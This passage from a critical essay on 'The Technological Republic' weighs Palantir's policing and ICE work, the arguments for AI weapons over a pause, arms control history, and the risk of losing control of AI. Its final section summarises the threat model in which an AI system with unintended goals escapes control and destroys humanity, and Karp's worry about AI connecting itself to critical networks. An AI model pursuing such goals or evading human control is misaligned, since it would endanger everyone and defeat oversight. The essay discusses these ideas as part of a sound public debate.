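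The argument has some force, because crime falls hardest on people with little money or influence. The book also applies it to more than databases. According to Liberties, the book portrays critics of facial recognition as aloof from the dangers that ordinary Americans face, and attributes opposition to armed police drones to a "fear of the unknown".

Liberties replies that Karp and Zamiska barely try to state the other side. In its paraphrase, the book leaves readers to choose between backing new technology and wishing their fellow citizens dead. The sentence about luxury beliefs does have this fault. It attacks the view that advanced technology and software have "no place in local law enforcement", which is far more sweeping than an objection to one method, such as scanning every face on a street. Liberties also asks whether Palantir's founders would have dismissed Jefferson, Madison and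 Adams as elites whose luxury beliefs endangered American lives. The question has merit. The right to a fair trial lets some guilty people go free, and the American founders accepted this because they expected governments to abuse their power. An ethics that judges by results has to count those abuses too.

Barthold objects to the book's account of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of facial recognition. He writes that Karp and Zamiska say the ACLU takes this position because it fails to understand the issues, not because it cares deeply about civil liberties. He finds this odd in a book that complains about a shortage of authentic belief, and says Karp and Zamiska "simply ignore or belittle" the convictions they dislike.

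### New Orleans

Palantir's work in New Orleans is a fair test of both sides' arguments. Type Investigations (2018) reported that the company had supplied software to a secretive police programme that traced people's ties to gang members, outlined their criminal histories, analysed social media and made predictions about individuals. Gang violence was a real problem in the city. Members of two gangs were accused of 25 murders, and the police chief at the time, Ronal Serpas, named Palantir's software as one of the tools his department used to identify gang members.

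But hardly anyone outside the department knew about the programme. According to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, even the city council didn't know until the Verge exposed it in 2018, after which it quietly ended. This complicates the charge of luxury belief. The people with most at stake lived in the neighbourhoods where the murders happened and where the police were mapping people's friends and relatives. They might have supported the programme, but neither they nor their elected councillors had a chance to say so. Secrecy also makes it very hard to judge a programme by its results, because nobody independent can measure them.

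New Orleans has since had a second dispute, over a separate network of cameras with live facial recognition. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that supporters credit the technology with a fall in crime. It may have helped, but crime was falling in many American cities at the time, so the fall alone is weak evidence. In a joint statement with its Louisiana branch, the ACLU (2025) complained that the police had secretly used the network to track and arrest residents without the council's approval, in violation of local law. Jay Stanley (2026) wrote for the ACLU in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the programme was still running a year later, despite a claim that it had paused.

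Both statements came out after the book, so they can't establish what the ACLU was thinking when Karp and Zamiska wrote about it, but they show that its case doesn't depend on a misunderstanding of the technology. If the software had worked perfectly, the police would still have been breaking a city law, and the ACLU would have had more reason to worry about a tool that could follow anyone.

The argument about drones has a similar gap. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised remarks by Adam Bry, the head of the drone maker Skydio. Bry had called it very easy, but misguided, to "sit back in a Silicon Valley office" and write a policy against uses that seem evil. Karp and Zamiska would presumably agree. But EFF points out that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on laws. Engineers can leave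 such decisions to elected governments only if those governments make them. Until they do, a company that drops its own restrictions leaves the choice to the police.

### Orwell and the crowd

The New Republic draws attention to a passage on George Orwell in which Karp and Zamiska blame public shaming more than surveillance for the threat to freedom. This fits the preface, where they write that too many leaders hide their beliefs for fear of punishment "in the contemporary public sphere".

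People do censor themselves for fear of a crowd, and it is fair for a book about conformity to include this. But the book's reading of Orwell is lopsided. The telescreens in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* frighten people because the Thought Police are watching and can make them disappear, which an angry crowd on the internet usually can't do. Emphasizing public shaming over state surveillance also suits Palantir, which sells software to police forces and intelligence agencies.

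The Orwell passage also flatters the reader. If disapproval is the great danger, a person who supports police surveillance can feel like a dissident, and the ACLU starts to look like the oppressor. The New Republic ends its review with a similar comparison. Karp's doctoral adviser, Karola Brede, once analysed a speech by the German novelist Martin Walser, which she thought sided with antisemites without using openly antisemitic language. She argued that Walser flattered his listeners that they were taking part in "a daring intellectual exercise" while he stirred up anti-intellectual feelings. The reviewer can think of few better descriptions of *The Technological Republic*. The comparison is harsh and concerns the book's technique more than its opinions, but it describes the Orwell passage fairly well.

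### Immigration enforcement and Palantir's safeguards

The fiercest argument about Palantir and civil liberties concerns its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people in the country without permission. The New Republic recalls protests over this work in 2018 and 2019, before the book was published, and the argument intensified after Donald Trump returned to office. Eby describes Gotham, Palantir's main product for governments, as software that combines scattered databases into detailed profiles, which help with everything from drone strikes abroad to deportations at home. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Philosopher in the Valley*, Michael Steinberger's biography of Karp, notes that opponents of Trump's immigration crackdown criticise the ICE contracts, and that Karp insists on high standards of ethics and data privacy. The review also finds the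 biography vague about how the technology works, a common problem in this dispute.

Palantir says in its annual filing that it does not collect, mine or sell data, and that customers use its software to bring together data "to which they already have access". According to the filing, customers can limit what each user sees based on the user's role, the purpose of the search and the time it requires. They can also require analysts to justify searches in writing, and the software keeps records that auditors can inspect. Palantir says that computers alone should not make decisions affecting people's rights to freedom, opportunity and happiness. The company says it employs a team of privacy and civil liberties engineers, consults a council of independent experts, and turns down work when it cannot find an ethically responsible way to do it.

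These features are real, and a police force that uses them properly is easier to hold to account than one with a shared password and a spreadsheet. But most of the safeguards enforce the customer's own rules. They can stop an ICE officer from looking up an ex-wife, but they are much less use to someone who objects to ICE's own policies. In Palantir's best example, its software runs the central analytics system of a large police agency in northern Europe, where, the company says, it helps to carry out the agency's "rigorous privacy policies". An agency with lax policies could use the same software to carry those out. Four of the company's five examples involve European customers or European law, and none involves immigration enforcement.

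The point about access has a similar weakness. An agency may be entitled to consult a tax file, a visa record and a list of addresses separately, yet learn something new about a person when software combines them. Palantir sells software that does this, so it can't really treat the customer's prior access as settling the civil liberties question.

Several kinds of record would help settle this question, which neither side can resolve by describing its intentions. The first is the audit logs that Palantir's software already keeps. An inspector general or outside auditor could sample them to find out how often officers searched for people with no link to a case, how often supervisors rejected a justification, and whether anyone faced discipline for misuse. If the logs showed that managers regularly caught and punished misuse, the company's account would be much more convincing.

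Contracts would show which databases ICE may connect, how long it may keep the results, and whether Palantir can suspend its service if the agency breaks the law. Without that power, the company's principles would have little practical effect after the sale. Court records would show whether people facing prosecution or deportation learned that the software had helped to identify them, and whether they could challenge its mistakes. Palantir could also publish examples of police or immigration work that it has refused. Publishers Weekly mentions that Karp won't do business with Russia or China, but this is evidence of his loyalty to the United States, and the dispute is about what he would refuse to do for it.

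## The dispute over AI weapons and AI risk

Police software is a small part of what Karp and Zamiska want engineers to build. Much of Part I of the book calls for AI weapons, including swarms of drones, robots and the software to direct them. They expect these weapons to deter other countries from starting wars.

### The argument

Karp (2023), in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, made the case in the New York Times nineteen months before the book came out. He compared the choice facing AI researchers to the one that J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues faced when they built the atomic bomb. Meyer (2023), in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, urged caution and noted that many people were drawing this parallel, including Christopher Nolan, whose film about Oppenheimer had just opened. Some of the essay's wording returns in the book, and the argument in both has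 four steps:

1. Advanced AI carries real risks, and putting it into weapons adds to them.
2. Hostile states will build AI weapons whatever the West does.
3. Superior weapons in the hands of free and democratic societies deter war.
4. The West should therefore build AI weapons quickly, and should not pause.

Karp takes the technology seriously. He writes that even the scientists who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not know how or why the models work. In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Earlier models had failed at the task, but GPT-4 suggested putting the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and the laptop on top of the eggs. The researchers saw "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in GPT-4, and the title of the book's second chapter, "Sparks of Intelligence", echoes their phrase.

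In the third chapter, "The Winner's Fallacy", Karp and Zamiska argue that many people in the West believe liberal democracy won for good in the twentieth century, and so see no need to keep competing. In an extract published by Semafor, they warn that hesitation over military AI "will be punished". The title of the fourth chapter, "End of the Atomic Age", refers to their view that software will take over the role of the atomic bomb. In an excerpt in the Free Press, they write that the world has had "nearly a century of some version of peace" between great powers. They concede that this peace wasn't due to one weapon alone, but they argue that American military supremacy helped keep it, and they call for a new Manhattan Project.

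By the time Karp wrote his essay, more than 33,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of more advanced AI. He wrote that their concerns were "not unjustified", but that "the suggestion to halt the development of these technologies is misguided." His reason was that "our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about technology with military uses. *The Technological Republic, in brief*, the 22-point summary, repeats the sentence about adversaries in point 5, after the claim that "the question is not whether A.I. weapons will be built", but who will build them and for what purpose.

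### What a pause would stop

The extracts in Semafor and the Free Press argue for AI weapons without discussing what could go wrong with them. Karp has a partial defence in his 2023 essay, where he asks for regulation and technical barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to electrical grids, air traffic control, and defence and intelligence networks. He also wants to make sure that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator". The 22-point summary leaves out these safeguards and mentions AI only as a weapon and a deterrent. By November 2025 Karp was talking about accepting danger, according to Axios' *U.S. must "absorb a lot of risk" in AI race* (2025).

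The essay also treats pausing AI development and refusing to build AI weapons as the same decision. The open letter asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it did not ask anyone to stop building drones or targeting software. A government could buy drone swarms and still limit the training of the largest models.

Karp's best reply is that the largest models have military uses too. He would be right, since the AI company Anthropic has offered its models to the Pentagon through Palantir since 2024. But the case against a pause then depends on how much these models add to a country's defences, which Karp does not try to estimate in his essay.

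The book's account of a protest at OpenAI has a similar problem. Karp and Zamiska describe protesters who gathered outside the company's office in early 2024 and demanded that it stop working with the Pentagon. They present the protest as part of Silicon Valley's reluctance to help the military. The passage mentions only the Pentagon, but the Free Press excerpt links to the website of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, largely because it fears that people will lose control of it.

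### Will adversaries build whatever the West does?

Hostile states are working on AI weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a scholarly roundtable, lists AI and autonomous systems among the military capabilities that Russia is trying to develop. Karp and Zamiska go further and say that adversaries will proceed "whether or not we do", which implies that no Western decision could change what those states build.

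Karp's own precedent is a reason not to assume this. His essay ends with the letter that Albert Einstein, working with the physicist Leo Szilard, sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, urging the government to explore an atomic weapon. Karp does not mention that Einstein later regretted the letter. Einstein had feared a German bomb, and he said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

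Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb, as Allied intelligence had largely established by the end of 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because he thought the work was no longer justified, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese had first heard detailed surrender terms and refused them.

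The best reply is that Einstein could not have known any of this in 1939. Roosevelt had to act on the chance of a German bomb, and guessing wrong could have been catastrophic. This justifies starting the project, but not continuing it without checking what the enemy is doing. Karp also doesn't entirely hide the physicists' remorse, since he quotes Oppenheimer's 1947 remark that they "have known sin".

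Karp may be more open to a pause than the book suggests. *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), a machine-written gentic.news article that relies on a social media post, quotes him as saying that without adversaries "I would be very in favor of pausing this technology completely". If the quotation is accurate, he objects to a pause only because of what other governments would do, and he has a strong reason to look for signs that they might agree to limits.

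China's government was willing to discuss the dangers of AI before the book came out, despite Karp and Zamiska's claim that adversaries will not pause to debate military technology. In November 2023 China joined the United States, Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which says that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. A year later President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither statement is legally binding, and neither is evidence that the Chinese army has slowed its work on weapons.

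Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. Russia has resisted binding rules, which supports Karp's scepticism, but the United States has opposed a binding treaty too. The talks do not show whether rivals would accept a serious limit or keep to it, and the United States can't learn how far they would go unless it offers a binding limit itself.

The history of arms control supports both sides. In 1963, in the middle of an arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They both signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Software is easier to hide than a missile, so Karp could reasonably argue that nobody could verify a ban on AI weapons. He calls the debate theatrical, but this argument would be a serious contribution to it.

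Fortune (2026) reads the line about "theatrical debates" as an answer to employee resistance, noting that thirteen former Palantir employees wrote an open letter in 2025 criticising the company's work with the Trump administration. Yet elsewhere in the book Karp and Zamiska want engineers to argue more about right and wrong. In the Semafor extract they criticise Percy Bridgman, one of Oppenheimer's teachers, for holding that scientists find facts and have no moral responsibility for them. They also complain that young programmers don't ask what they ought to build. An engineer who asks that question and decides not to build weapons is following the book's advice.

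### Would AI deter war as the bomb did?

Deterrence depends on the other side knowing what it faces. After Hiroshima everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, but Karp describes the capabilities of AI as "far less visible". A government that underestimates its opponent's software may risk a war it would otherwise have avoided. Cheap weapons also spread. Karp and Zamiska point out that drone swarms will cost a fraction of what conventional weapons cost, which saves the United States money but also helps small states and armed groups afford them. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, even though the bomb was extremely hard to build.

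The Free Press excerpt also mentions Alfred Nobel's hope that dynamite "would end wars". Nobel died in 1896, and the First World War began eighteen years later.

A defender of the book could reply that AI weapons don't have to resemble nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If a country can reliably sink an invasion fleet with drones, its neighbours have a good reason not to send one, and nobody has to threaten a city. This form of deterrence is more modest and more believable, but it does not show that "the atomic age is ending", as point 12 of the summary puts it. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Russia has given nuclear weapons a larger role through new systems and doctrine, while Iran and North Korea have invested in missiles and cyber weapons to offset America's technological lead. An American lead in AI might therefore push some rivals to rely more on nuclear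 weapons.

An essay in The Nation (2025) accuses Karp of supporting "a new global technological arms race". Karp himself wrote in 2023 that an arms race "of a different kind" had begun. The disagreement is over whether winning it would make war less likely. One of the book's epigraphs comes from the economist and game theorist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power." But Schelling also worried that two armed countries, each afraid that the other would strike first, could stumble into a war that neither wanted. In 1961 he and Morton Halperin published a book arguing that enemies have a shared interest in arms control for this reason. Weapons that react in seconds increase the danger because they leave leaders less time to check whether an alarm is false. Karp's essay and the Semafor extract quote Schelling on threats but don't mention his work on arms control.

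### Whose ethics and whose purposes?

Current Affairs' *The Fables of Weapons Dealers* mocks Karp's foreign policy as little more than making other people "scared". Karp told the New York Times, "You scare the crap out of your adversaries." The book's answer is that it matters who does the scaring, and Karp and Zamiska want hard power so that "free and democratic societies" can prevail.

Karp told the New York Times in 2024 that America could very likely find itself at war with China, Russia and Iran at once, and that they would have a huge advantage because they do not share its moral standards. Liberties takes him to imply that America must embrace even weapons it finds morally offensive, in which case the least scrupulous country would decide what everyone else builds. Liberties asks what moral standards are worth "when they are set by our adversaries".

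A good answer to this objection is that a country can match an enemy's weapons without copying its conduct. The United States matched the Soviet arsenal for decades and did not become a police state. But this answer works only if the country keeps its own standards. Liberties points out that the United States went to war with Iran in late February 2026 without the approval of Congress, and that Karp cheered American operations there and in Venezuela as "one society just totally dominating". American strength may still deter attacks on America, but it did not prevent the war with Iran.

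The argument also requires the state to make good use of what companies build for it. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 raised the question of whether it would. Anthropic had started working with the Pentagon in 2025 on a military version of its technology. They then fell out over the terms of use, and people feared that the government might use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Karp, quoted by Fortune (2026), replied that there was "never a sense that these products would be used domestically" and that the Pentagon's terms concerned only "non-American citizens in a war context". Eight days earlier, according to Fortune (2026), he had told a conference that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and also failed the military, the result would be "nationalization of our technology".

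Karp's assurance is weak evidence about the Pentagon's plans, because Palantir sells to the Pentagon and plans can change, but the dispute doesn't prove that the Pentagon intended to spy on Americans. The dispute shows that a company can agree to work for the military and still care how the military uses its product. According to point 5 of the summary, the important questions are who builds AI weapons "and for what purpose". Anthropic had already agreed to supply the military, and the dispute was about the purpose.

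a16z's *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, from Andreessen Horowitz, uses a thought experiment to attack limits of this kind. The reader is a government official who wants to buy two atomic bombs from Oppenheimer, who now works for a private company called McBombalds. Oppenheimer replies that he and the board are not comfortable with dropping them on Japanese cities. It does seem wrong for a company's board to decide how an elected government fights a war. But a supplier that turns down a contract has not taken over the government, which can look for another supplier or ask Congress for a law. And a reader who thinks the bombing of Hiroshima was wrong may side with the board.

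### Losing control of AI

Critics of the book wrote a good deal about arms races, autonomous weapons and the people who would command them. The essays in The Nation and Liberties mainly discuss how governments and companies might use AI they control. The possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI gets far less attention. Liberties mentions the belief that ChatGPT is sentient and will enslave humanity, but only as an example of how far Silicon Valley has drifted from ordinary Americans.

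Karp and Zamiska come close to the subject in their preface, where they write that AI presents the first "plausible challenge to our species for creative supremacy in the world". They conclude that the West must urgently revisit questions of national identity and purpose. But a firmer national identity would not help engineers control a machine smarter than they are.

*A Thesis on the History of the 21st Century* (Fuelling, 2026), an essay in the left-wing magazine Cosmonaut, reviews the book alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot precisely choose the goals of the AI systems they train. In their view, a system much more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, would have both a reason and the ability to get rid of humanity. They conclude that governments should stop anyone from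 building such a system.

Fuelling does not believe the predictions of doom. He describes AI as mostly "a marketing term" and thinks these predictions help to sell it by making the technology seem world-changing. He is more worried that AI will train on its own output until culture stops producing anything new. He may be right that fear attracts investors, but the fear could still be justified. His claim that AI cannot achieve "true intelligence" was hard to reconcile with what AI systems could do by July 2026, when he published the essay. And the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe depends on what a system can do, not on whether it counts as intelligent in a philosophical sense.

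Karp had already addressed this argument in a 2023 essay. It quotes Yudkowsky, identified only as a commentator in Time magazine, who expected a too-powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth. Karp answers that some attempts to restrain AI may come from distrust of the public, and that adversaries will keep developing it regardless. The first point concerns people's motives, and Karp would not accept an argument about his own motives as a refutation of his book. The second doesn't help if Yudkowsky is right, because an AI that nobody controls would kill the winners of the race as well as the losers.

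In the same Time article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke an international ban, so he was relying on hard power, not the goodwill of hostile states. Karp can reject his prediction, as many AI researchers do, but he needs a reason to think that people can control very powerful AI. Yet in his own essay he writes that the scientists who build these models don't understand how they work.
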